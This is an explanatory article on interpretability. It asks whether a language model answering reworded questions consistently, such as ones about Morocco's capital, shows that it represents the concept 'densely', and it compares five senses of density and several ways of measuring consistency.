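# Inferring a language model's internal representations from the consistency of its answers

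## What is inferred from consistent answers?

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. It does this through a long computation on lists of numbers, and whatever it has retained from its training text about a subject such as Morocco must be encoded somewhere in that computation. Researchers call the form of this encoding a representation. Most people who use language models see only the answers to their questions, not the representations.

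Some people ask a model the same question in many ways, get the same answer every time, and find that other models give it too. They conclude that the concept behind the answer must have a dense representation inside the model. Questioning a model and analysing only its outputs is called behavioural probing. Whether it can support a conclusion about the model's internals depends on several claims that are easy to confuse with one another.

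### One question in ten wordings

Take the question of which city is the capital of Morocco. The answer is Rabat, although Casablanca is larger. Someone might ask it like this:

1. What is the capital of Morocco?
2. Which city is Morocco's capital?
3. Name the capital city of Morocco.
4. Complete the sentence: The capital of Morocco is
5. I keep forgetting which city is the capital of Morocco. Can you remind me?
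6. Was ist die Hauptstadt von Marokko?
7. Quelle est la capitale du Maroc ?
8. Rabat is the capital of which country?
9. True or false: Rabat is not the capital of Morocco.
10. Is Marrakesh the capital of Morocco?

Every line after the first is a reformulation, a changed version of the original question whose correct answer is the same or follows logically. Wordings 2 to 5 paraphrase the original, 6 and 7 translate it, and the last three ask different questions about the same fact. Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers to such a set agree, whether or not they are correct. Answers can agree without using the same words, as "Rabat", "Morocco", "false" and "no" do here.

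Suppose that three models each answer all ten questions, and that all thirty answers fit Rabat. Model A is closed, meaning that the public can send it text and read its replies, but its owner keeps the model itself private. Models B and C are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the weights (the numbers set during training), so anyone with enough hardware can run and inspect the models.

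1. Model A answers alike across paraphrases.
2. Model A answers alike when the question comes from other angles.
3. Other models answer likewise.
4. Dense representation is the best explanation of this agreement.

Conclusion: Model A represents the concept densely.

Philosophers call this pattern inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it to diagnose a disease from its symptoms. The observations do not guarantee the conclusion, and the strength of the argument depends on how the proposed cause compares with other possible causes.

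The paraphrase premise draws on Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus, and a person who knows this will state the same facts about Venus under either name. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, apply this distinction to language models. A model that has learned mostly from text has no direct access to the world that ties different expressions together. They therefore test whether it has nonetheless built its "representational space" in a way that makes it respond consistently to different forms with one meaning. The model under test writes the paraphrases and translations itself, so a mismatch between its answers cannot come merely from a researcher's own view of which sentences mean the same.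 Ohmer and colleagues claim only that consistent responses would suggest the model might be linking the expressions to a common meaning, which does not by itself establish density.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis, describes paraphrases as "a window into the heart of language models". This idea is appealing because when a model gives the same answer to a reworded question, something other than the wording seems to be producing the answer.

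Asking from other angles can also test whether a model knows more about a subject than one correct sentence. In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model that answers "yes" to "Are mountains tall?" knows what a mountain is. They propose to find out by asking it about relevant background knowledge. Their questions range more widely than the ten above, since a model could be right about the height of mountains and wrong about their geology without contradicting itself.

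Agreement between models could tell an outsider something about their internal representations if different models tend to form similar ones. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2024 that they increasingly do. They reason that models trained on different data are all learning from traces of the same world, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). The article also reports that critics such as Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, think the differences between models reveal more than the similarities.

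*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) draws a weaker inference about internal representations. It treats a correct answer to just one of several paraphrases as strong evidence that a model has "internalized" the information, because a model composing its answer freely could write almost anything and is unlikely to be right by luck. This argument is weaker for the Morocco question, where a guesser has only a handful of well-known cities to choose from. The paper adds that one correct answer implies neither robustness nor reliability. If one correct answer is enough to show that the information is present, nine more must be evidence of something about how the model holds it, which is what "dense" is supposed to describe.

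### From a question to an output distribution

Tracing how a model processes wording 4 helps show what the conclusion is about. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the standard textbook account of how they work.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table and combines it with information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. This lets the vector at the final word "is" take in information from "capital" and "Morocco". A small network then transforms each token's vector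 separately and adds the result to that vector.

A hidden state is the vector a model holds for a token at a given layer. (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls it the "residual stream state".) It depends on context. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken, but replacing "tired" with "wide" makes it mean the road. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model reading from left to right has not yet read "tired" or "wide" when it processes "it", so the hidden state there might carry aspects of both the chicken and the road.

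After the last layer the model takes the hidden state of the final token, *h*, and multiplies it by a matrix *U* to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s = hU, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here *s* is the list of scores and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that token *k* comes next. Together, these probabilities form the output distribution. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same model can give different answers to the same question. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

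Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, hidden states of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each token it processes therefore has 126 hidden states, a little over two million numbers in all, but the user sees only the answer, "Rabat".

A model also has no single place where Morocco's capital is stored. The ten wordings of the question contain different tokens, so they produce different hidden states. A researcher who wants to study how the model represents the capital has to choose which token and layer to examine.

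### Reading hidden states with a trained probe

The numbers in a hidden state are not labeled. To find out whether they contain some piece of information, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts that information from hidden states.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) explain the method using truth as an example. A researcher runs "China is bigger than the Vatican" through a model, records the activations at one layer and labels them "true". The activations for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" get the label "false". The researcher trains a classifier on many such examples, then tests whether it can label new statements from their activations alone. If it does well, researchers infer that the model represents truth at that layer. For Morocco, one could do the same with statements of the form "X is the capital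 of Y", keeping some countries out of the training set to test the classifier on.

Interpreting a trained probe also requires inference. Friedman and Duede note that the label "true" may coincide with a property such as "widely believed by experts" in every training example, so the probe's success doesn't show which of the two it detects. They also describe a probe that was trained on affirmative statements and did not generalize to negated ones. Even when a probe can extract information from a model, the model may not use that information to compose its answer.

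Behavioural probing uses only a list of questions and the model's answers, so it works on any model that can answer questions. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with the kind of probing that applies a classifier to a model's hidden states.

### Who can look inside

This method appeals largely because it needs only a model's text output. Outsiders cannot train a probe on a model whose hidden states they cannot access. Some services return probabilities along with the text, and Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, note that attempts to reconstruct a model's internal components from outside typically rely on these. Text alone gives an outsider less information, but anyone can ask a chatbot ten questions in a few minutes. If consistent answers did reveal how a model represents a concept, the public could learn something about models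 whose internals only their owners can inspect.

Psychologists face a similar restriction. They cannot observe what a word means in a speaker's head, so they use behaviour to infer how meanings are organised. In a word-association task, a participant sees a cue such as "dog" and produces whatever comes to mind, such as "cat", "leash" or "bark". In a forced-choice task, the participant gets a fixed list and picks the words most closely related to the cue. The responses to each cue over many trials form its profile. Psychologists treat cues with similar profiles as close in meaning, and they build a map of the speaker's vocabulary from the similarities between all pairs of cues. Schiekiera and colleagues describe association behaviour used this way as a measurement device.

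The psychologist's method is loosely parallel to inference from consistent answers. The psychologist uses the pattern of responses across many cues to map which meanings lie near which others, while the inference about Morocco uses identical responses to a single question to conclude something about a single concept. If every participant answered "cat" to "dog", the psychologist would learn that the link is strong, but would still need a theory to say what kind of mental representation makes it strong.

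Open-weight models remove the restriction. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that both behaviour and internal representations can be observed in a language model, but not in people, and they have run association tasks on eight open-weight models to compare the two. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) is closer to the Morocco case. It examines whether the internal representations that support an answer stay the same when a model keeps answering correctly under changing conditions. For Models B and C, a researcher can store the hidden states for all ten wordings with the ten answers, and so test the inference by comparing behaviour and hidden states in the same model on the same items. Applying the finding to Model A requires the further assumption that A resembles B and C internally.

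Behavioural evidence is still useful when researchers can inspect a model's internals. Friedman and Duede argue that determining whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions requires observing it across many contexts, and that even perfect access to its internals may not settle the question.

### How the premises come apart

Each premise can be false while others are true. Suppose Model A answers "Rabat" to the first four wordings and "Casablanca" to the chatty fifth one. It is then inconsistent across paraphrases, even if it handles the reversal and the negation correctly. Or it may answer "Rabat" to every paraphrase but "true" to wording 9, which asserts that Rabat is not the capital. Its answers are then consistent across paraphrases but contradict its answer to the negation.

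Agreement between models is separate from the consistency of each model's answers. Model A could answer "Rabat" to every wording of a question while Model B always answers "Marrakesh", so that each is consistent but they disagree. All three models could also answer "Rabat" to the first wording and "Casablanca" to the fifth, so that they agree with one another but each is inconsistent. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as in Ohmer and colleagues' illustration of their method, where a model names Marrakesh as Morocco's capital in English and Marrakesch in German.

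Asking more questions can show whether the answers agree, but this alone cannot show whether dense representation best explains the agreement. All thirty answers could fit Rabat because the training text contained the fact in all ten wordings. A model that had stored ten independent associations would then pass the test as well as a model with a single rich representation of Morocco. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence that distinguishes them and a definition of "dense", which researchers use for several different properties of a network.

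## What do "dense" and "sparse" representation mean?

Someone who claims that a model represents Morocco densely may have any of five things in mind:

- activation density: how evenly a hidden state's magnitude spreads over its coordinates, the individual numbers in the vector
- feature density: how many learned features are active on an input, or how often one feature is active across inputs
- neighbourhood density: how many other items lie close to a given item in the space of hidden states
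- redundancy: how many separate internal routes can produce the same answer
- data coverage: how often, and in how many wordings, something occurs in the training text

Data coverage is a property of the text, not of the model, although people often confuse the two kinds of property. "Sparse" is just as ambiguous. For example, engineers call a network sparse when they have deleted many of its weights to save computation, a meaning unrelated to how the network represents any particular concept.

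### Activation density

The hidden states (10,0,0,0) and (5,5,5,5) both have length 10, because the squares of each one's coordinates add up to 100. Activation density describes how evenly a hidden state's magnitude is spread across its coordinates, so it is as low as possible for (10,0,0,0), which has all its magnitude in one coordinate, and as high as possible for (5,5,5,5), which spreads it equally. Activation sparsity is the opposite of activation density.

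Real hidden states fall somewhere in between, so researchers need a scale. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, rely mainly on a measure called Top-k Energy. The energy of a coordinate is its square, and Top-k Energy is the share of the total energy that the largest *k* per cent of coordinates hold:

$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k(h)} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

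Here *h* is the hidden state, *d* is its number of coordinates and *T<sub>k</sub>(h)* is the set of the largest *k* per cent of those coordinates by absolute value. In a vector of four coordinates, the top 25% is one coordinate, which holds 100% of the energy in (10,0,0,0) and 25% in (5,5,5,5).

Hoyer sparsity compares two ways of measuring a vector's size. One adds up the absolute values of the coordinates (written ‖*h*‖₁), and the other is ordinary length (‖*h*‖₂):

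$$\text{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|h\|_1 / \|h\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

For (10,0,0,0), both sizes are 10, so their ratio is 1 and the formula gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. For (5,5,5,5), the absolute values add up to 20, so the ratio is 2 and the result is 0.

Effective rank runs in the opposite direction, with higher values for denser vectors. It treats each coordinate's share of the energy as a probability and computes the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

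$$p_i = \frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}, \qquad \text{EffRank}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of coordinates that carry the vector's energy, and dividing by *d* makes it a fraction of the total. A vector with its energy split equally between two of its four coordinates has an effective rank of 2/4.

| Hidden state | Top-25% Energy | Hoyer sparsity | Effective rank |
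|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | 1 | 0.25 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 50% | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 25% | 0 | 1 |

Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that the top 10% of coordinates held between 42% and 47% of the energy in the last hidden state, with an effective rank between 0.45 and 0.50. For a long vector of independent random numbers from a bell curve, the corresponding values are about 44% and 0.48. The energy in these hidden states was therefore spread about as evenly as in random noise, and researchers are interpreting small departures from that level.

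All three measures also depend on the coordinate system. In some parts of a network, individual coordinates have a special status because the network applies a function to each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that the coordinates of the hidden states passed between a transformer's layers lack this status, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean something. One can rotate (10,0,0,0) into (5,5,5,5) and adjust the weights so that every output stays the same.

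The same token score can come from one large coordinate or from many small ones, so activation density alone doesn't predict consistency. Jin and colleagues argue that hidden states become denser as a model gets more training on a pattern. If models also answer familiar questions more consistently, density would still correlate with consistency without causing it.

### Features and superposition

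Many researchers doubt that coordinates are the right thing to count and look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about a bridge". Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. Their working definition is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to (a neuron is a single coordinate with special status).

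They also assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If two features with directions *w*₁ and *w*₂ are active with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, the hidden state is *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂. Word vectors provide well-known evidence for this assumption, since subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives approximately "queen". The assumption may not always hold. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

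A space with *n* coordinates has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has coordinates by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two coordinates and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

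In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. This false signal is called interference. The network can remove it by subtracting a threshold and setting anything negative to zero. But if the two features on either side of a third are active together, their vectors add up to one that points in the third feature's direction. The absent feature then reads 0.62 while the two active ones read only 0.19 each, so no threshold can remove the false signal and keep the real ones. Superposition works if features are rarely active together in this way.

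Interference is much milder in large models, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes interference as the distortion that comes with a network's added capacity. One measure of how tightly features are packed is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions, divided by the number of coordinates. For a pentagon of five directions of length 1 in two coordinates, that gives 2.5 features per coordinate.

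This theory suggests a possible link to consistency. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed into superposition with less loss. Features for a well-known country might then have less interference than those for an obscure one, so rewording a question about it would be less likely to change the answer. However, the argument rests on toy models, and neither meaning of feature density measures how clean a feature's direction is.

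### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

To count features, researchers first have to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Given a hidden state *x*, the autoencoder computes a strength *f<sub>i</sub>* for every feature in the dictionary and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

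$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors *e<sub>i</sub>* and *w<sub>i</sub>* and the constants *b<sub>i</sub>* and *c* are all learned. Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|w_i\|_2$$

The squared term penalizes errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The other term penalizes activity, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt hidden states accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. One feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

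Feature density can mean either how many features are active on one token or how often one feature is active across tokens. In a table with a row for every token in a large body of text, a column for every feature, and a tick wherever a feature is active, the first is the number of ticks in a row and the second is the number in a column. The average number of ticks per row is usually called *L*₀ (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

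The two are easy to confuse because their totals have to match. With 1,000 features and an average of 20 active per token, each feature might fire on 2% of tokens, or 20 features might fire on every token and the other 980 never. Both cases have the same average count per input, but individual features fire at very different rates.

### Features that fire all the time

The training penalty favours features that rarely fire, so researchers were puzzled to find some that fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these were faults of the method, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They removed the directions of features that fired on more than 10% of tokens from the hidden states, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Hardly any frequently firing features appeared. When they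 instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the frequent ones came back. The frequent features therefore reflect something in the model's hidden states, not an accident of training the autoencoder.

Sun and colleagues also explained what some of these features do. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the", and others raise the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Some in the middle layers seem to track the topic of the current passage, so their meaning changes from text to text. More than half of the frequent features remain unexplained, and most of the analysis concerns one model.

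These jobs are useful on almost any text, so the features fire often. A feature for Morocco would be useful only on text related to Morocco. It should fire rarely, however much the model has learned about the country, so a model can hardly represent Morocco "densely" in this sense.

A frequent feature can still affect consistency. Sun and colleagues found a pair of such features that helps regulate the entropy of the output distribution, and removing the pair lowered that entropy. Lower entropy makes randomly drawn answers more alike. Two models could therefore store the same information about Morocco but differ in consistency because of a feature unrelated to the country.

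"Dense" more naturally means that many features are active on one input, since a rich concept might well activate many features. But the count depends partly on the autoencoder used to measure it. Some autoencoders activate a fixed number of features on every token. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes one that activates more features on text it rates as more complex, so a high count there reflects the autoencoder's design rather than a discovery about the language model.

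Wording changes the count as well. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that as more adjectives came before a noun, a growing share of the features that had been active on the noun dropped out in the models it covers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, drew more than half of their activation from 30 tokens. A paraphrase that avoids those tokens could switch the features off without changing the meaning or the answer. Because the count varies with wording in this way, it doesn't give a clear prediction about consistency, even if autoencoder features are accepted as a standard.

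### Neighbourhood density

Researchers can also treat a hidden state as a point in space. If they run thousands of questions through a model and keep one hidden state per question from the same layer, some points will lie in crowded regions and others far from the rest. A point's nearest neighbours are the points at the smallest distance from it.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues, in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), measured this crowding for 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 school and university subjects. They took the hidden state of the last token in each prompt and estimated the density around point *i* as

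$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N V_i}$$

where *N* is the number of points and *V<sub>i</sub>* is the volume of a ball around the point that just reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour. They set *k* to 16. If the sixteenth neighbour is close, the ball is small and the density is high.

Volume depends on dimension, and the relevant one is the intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room, but its intrinsic dimension is two because an ant walking on it can move in only two independent directions. Similarly, hidden states with thousands of coordinates may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

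One can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between points alone. In *D* dimensions, the number of points within a radius *r* grows roughly as *r<sup>D</sup>*, so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the radius by about 2<sup>1/*D*</sup>. On a flat sheet, the radius grows by 41%. If it grows by only 5%, the intrinsic dimension is about 14. Doimo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ratios of such radii. In Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, the intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to about 14 in the middle of the network. Each of these values describes the whole set of questions at one layer. A local intrinsic dimension is estimated the same way within the neighbourhood of one item, and it can differ between items.

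Whether a dense neighbourhood predicts more or less consistency depends on which questions are in it. If the points around wording 1 of the Morocco question are its own paraphrases, the model treats them almost identically and should tend to give them the same answer. If they are questions about the capitals of Algeria and Tunisia, or about Morocco's largest city, high density would predict less consistency, because a small shift in the hidden state could bring it closer to a question with a different answer.

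The researcher's choice of items and the prompt also matter. Adding fifty more questions about capitals raises the density around Rabat without changing the model. When Doimo and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, the clusters in the early layers of Llama 3 8B matched the subjects of the questions far better, with agreement rising from below 0.27 to 0.82 on an index where 1 is a perfect match.

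### Redundancy

A model represents a fact redundantly if it can reach the answer by more than one internal route. Researchers look for such routes by removing components. For example, they might replace the output of one attention head (one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel within a layer) with zeros and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose that two routes each add 3 to the score of "Rabat", that "Casablanca" has a score of 2, and that no other token matters. With both routes, "Rabat" has a score of 6 and a probability of 98%. Removing one route lowers its score to 3 and its probability to 73%, but the model still answers "Rabat". Removing both lowers its score to 0 and its probability to 12%, and the model answers "Casablanca". Someone who removed only one route and looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the route did nothing.

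In this example, the probability reveals that the removed route contributed to the answer, but it doesn't always. If the remaining route doubles its contribution when the other is missing, "Rabat" stays at 98%. So if removing a component changes nothing, the component may have had no role in the answer, or others may have compensated for its loss.

To tell these apart, a researcher has to remove components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts 234 components in Gemma 2 2B, which form 27,261 pairs. It also counts 239,616 individual neurons in the model's small networks, which form almost 29 billion pairs.

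Of the five senses, redundancy gives the most direct prediction. If a change of wording disables one route and another still leads to "Rabat", the answer stays the same. This requires the routes to agree, since a second route that leads to "Casablanca" would make the answers less stable.

Answering every wording correctly does not imply that a model has backup routes to the answer. A model could answer all ten wordings correctly through a single route. The model that stored ten independent associations has ten routes to "Rabat" but only one for each wording, so it has no backup either and might fail on an eleventh wording.

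### Data coverage

Data coverage is the easiest of the five to understand but often the hardest to measure, because developers of closed models seldom publish their training text. When the text is public, researchers can count what it contains. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) counted n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive tokens) in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found that many short sequences were over a million times more frequent than a baseline sequence.

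However, counts of exact sequences are a poor measure of how often a fact appears. "Rabat, the Moroccan capital" and "Morocco is governed from Rabat" support the same answer but share almost no words. A useful measure would count both how often the fact appears and how many different wordings express it.

Good coverage should make a model's answers more consistent, at least across the wordings in the text, even when the answer is a mistake that many web pages repeat.

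### How the senses come apart

Activation density can be low when feature density is high, and vice versa, so it matters which one a person means. Suppose a single feature has the direction (½,½,½,½) and is active with strength 10. The hidden state is then (5,5,5,5), with magnitude in every coordinate. Now add three more features, with the directions (½,½,−½,−½), (½,−½,½,−½) and (½,−½,−½,½), and let all four be active with strength 5. Their contributions cancel except in the first coordinate, so the hidden state is (10,0,0,0). This state has four times as many active features as the first, but the lowest possible activation density.

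Real networks also spread concepts over shared coordinates. Researchers in the online interpretability journal Transformer Circuits Thread described several features that had specific causal effects but did not correspond to single neurons. For each of four word classes, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, picked the 80 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B that were most active on average. About 38% of the coordinates they collected were in the top 80 for all four classes. With an autoencoder's features instead, the overlap fell to about 18%. A concept may therefore use many coordinates but share most of them with other concepts.

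Phrases that are densely covered in the training text can also have sparse feature representations. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the more frequent an n-gram was, the fewer autoencoder features it activated and the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its hidden state. They attribute this to the autoencoder's own training, in which common tokens appear so often that they get features of their own, while rarer tokens have to share.

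A concept may even lack a feature. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, yet they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They suggest that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it, so the missing features may reflect the limits of the dictionary more than those of the model.

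The inference about Morocco therefore means something different under each sense of "dense", and its chance of being right differs too. Even where density would make answers more consistent, consistent answers are evidence of density only if they would be less likely without it.

| Sense of "dense" | How to measure it | What it would predict about consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Activation density | Top-k Energy, Hoyer sparsity or effective rank of a hidden state | Nothing by itself; the two may go together if both increase with familiarity |
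| Feature density, on one input | Number of autoencoder features active on a token | No clear prediction, because the count varies with the autoencoder and the wording |
| Feature density, across inputs | Share of tokens on which a feature is active | Nothing about a specific concept, whose features should fire rarely |
| Neighbourhood density | Distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, adjusted for intrinsic dimension | More consistency if the neighbours are paraphrases; less if they are questions with other answers |
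| Redundancy | Effect of removing components one at a time and together | More consistency when a rewording disables one route, provided the others lead to the same answer |
| Data coverage | Frequency of a fact in the training text and number of wordings that express it | More consistency across the wordings covered, whether the answer is right or wrong |

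## How is consistency measured, and what can cause it?

To measure consistency, a researcher needs questions that should all have the same answer, a rule for deciding when two answers agree, and a score that summarises the agreement. Each choice affects the result. Even a perfect score has several possible causes, some of them unrelated to how the model represents the subject.

### Building a set of reformulations

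In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, an early and widely reused set of 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Each relation has between 2 and 20 templates. The team began with one template per relation, for example "X was born in Y". They then added paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, discarding the wrong ones, and searched Wikipedia for other sentences that express the same relation. Annotators wrote more templates, and two other experts checked the whole set.

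Elazar and colleagues tested whether the templates had the same meaning by showing graduate students pairs of sentences, some of which were not paraphrases. The students' judgements matched the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the other pairs. ParaRel also scores consistency only on relations with a single correct answer, because otherwise a model could give different answers that are both right, such as naming Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one wording and Bulgaria in another.

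Researchers now often let language models write the reformulations. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, had three models rewrite 1,000 questions in six languages. They treat two questions as equivalent if both ask for the same information and their answers are interchangeable. When they checked 300 of the English and Italian rewrites by hand, about 95% passed. Even at that rate, 37% of sets of nine reformulations would contain at least one faulty question, assuming errors are independent.

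Translation errors can make a model's answers inconsistent across languages. Ohmer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate addition problems whose numbers were written as words. It got both numbers right in 99.6% of the German translations but only 81.0% of the Swedish ones, so some of its inconsistency in Swedish arithmetic came from solving problems with the wrong numbers.

Reformulations also differ in how much they test. Roughly from least to most, the main kinds are:

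| Kind | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | "what is the capital of morocco" | Only capitals, punctuation or layout |
| Paraphrase | "Name the capital city of Morocco." | The words |
| Translation | "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Marokko?" | The language |
| Reversed question | "Rabat is the capital of which country?" | Which part of the fact is given and which is missing |
| Negation | "True or false: Rabat is not the capital of Morocco." | The claim, so the correct reply changes too |
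| Entailed question | "Is Marrakesh the capital of Morocco?" | The answer depends on a second fact, that Morocco has only one capital |

A model that had memorised the string "the capital of Morocco is Rabat" might pass the first two kinds and fail the reversed question. Ohmer and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT models which had learned "A is B" failed to generalise to "B is A". Translation tests more than paraphrase because some of what a model has learned can be easier to access in one language than in another. In Ohmer and colleagues' own results, GPT-3.5 answered questions about Dutch writers almost 4% more accurately in Dutch than on average across five languages.

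Failures on entailed questions are harder to interpret, since the model may lack the second fact instead of the first.

### Turning answers into a number

Suppose that a model gets ten wordings that all ask for the name of Morocco's capital, and that it answers "Rabat" eight times, "Casablanca" once and "Marrakesh" once. Elazar and colleagues measure pairwise agreement, the share of all pairs of answers that match. If *n* answers fall into groups and group *c* contains *n<sub>c</sub>* of them, pairwise agreement is

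$$A = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Ten answers form 45 pairs. The eight "Rabat" answers make 28 matching pairs and the other two answers match nothing, so *A* = 28/45 = 0.62.

Some answers would match even if the model were guessing. The usual correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance, *A*<sub>chance</sub>, and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement is still 1:

$$A_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

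If a guesser picked at random from ten cities, two guesses would match 10% of the time, and the corrected score for the Rabat example would be 0.58. On a yes-or-no question, two random guesses match half the time. Eight "yes" answers and two "no" answers therefore have a corrected score of only 0.29, even though their pairwise agreement, 0.64, is slightly higher than in the Rabat example.

Another option is to compute entropy, which the previous section used to measure how a hidden state's energy spreads over coordinates. Here it measures how answers spread over groups, with *p<sub>c</sub>* as the share of answers in group *c*:

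$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

For shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 = 2.30 if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which the entropy in this example is 0.28.

Sets that mix several kinds of reformulation are hard to score this way. For example, the answer "no" to "Is Marrakesh the capital of Morocco?" is compatible with both "Rabat" and "Casablanca" as answers to "What is the capital of Morocco?", but those two answers are incompatible with each other. The "no" belongs to neither answer's group, so it is safer to report a separate score for each kind of reformulation.

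### Grouping answers by meaning

A chatbot asked for the capital of Morocco might write "Rabat", "It's Rabat" or "Morocco's capital is Rabat", and a measure that compares wording would count these as three different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this problem by computing entropy over the answers' meanings.

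To measure consistency, researchers put one question to a model ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A second language model then takes each answer in turn and checks whether it and an answer in an existing group entail each other. If they do, the new answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. The check takes the question into account, because "Rabat" on its own doesn't entail anything about Morocco. The entropy of the groups is called the semantic entropy.

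In the full version, *p<sub>c</sub>* is the total probability that the model assigns to the sampled answers in a group, adjusted for their length. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that only counts answers, as in the Rabat example. It worked about as well, so an outsider can use the method on a model that returns only text.

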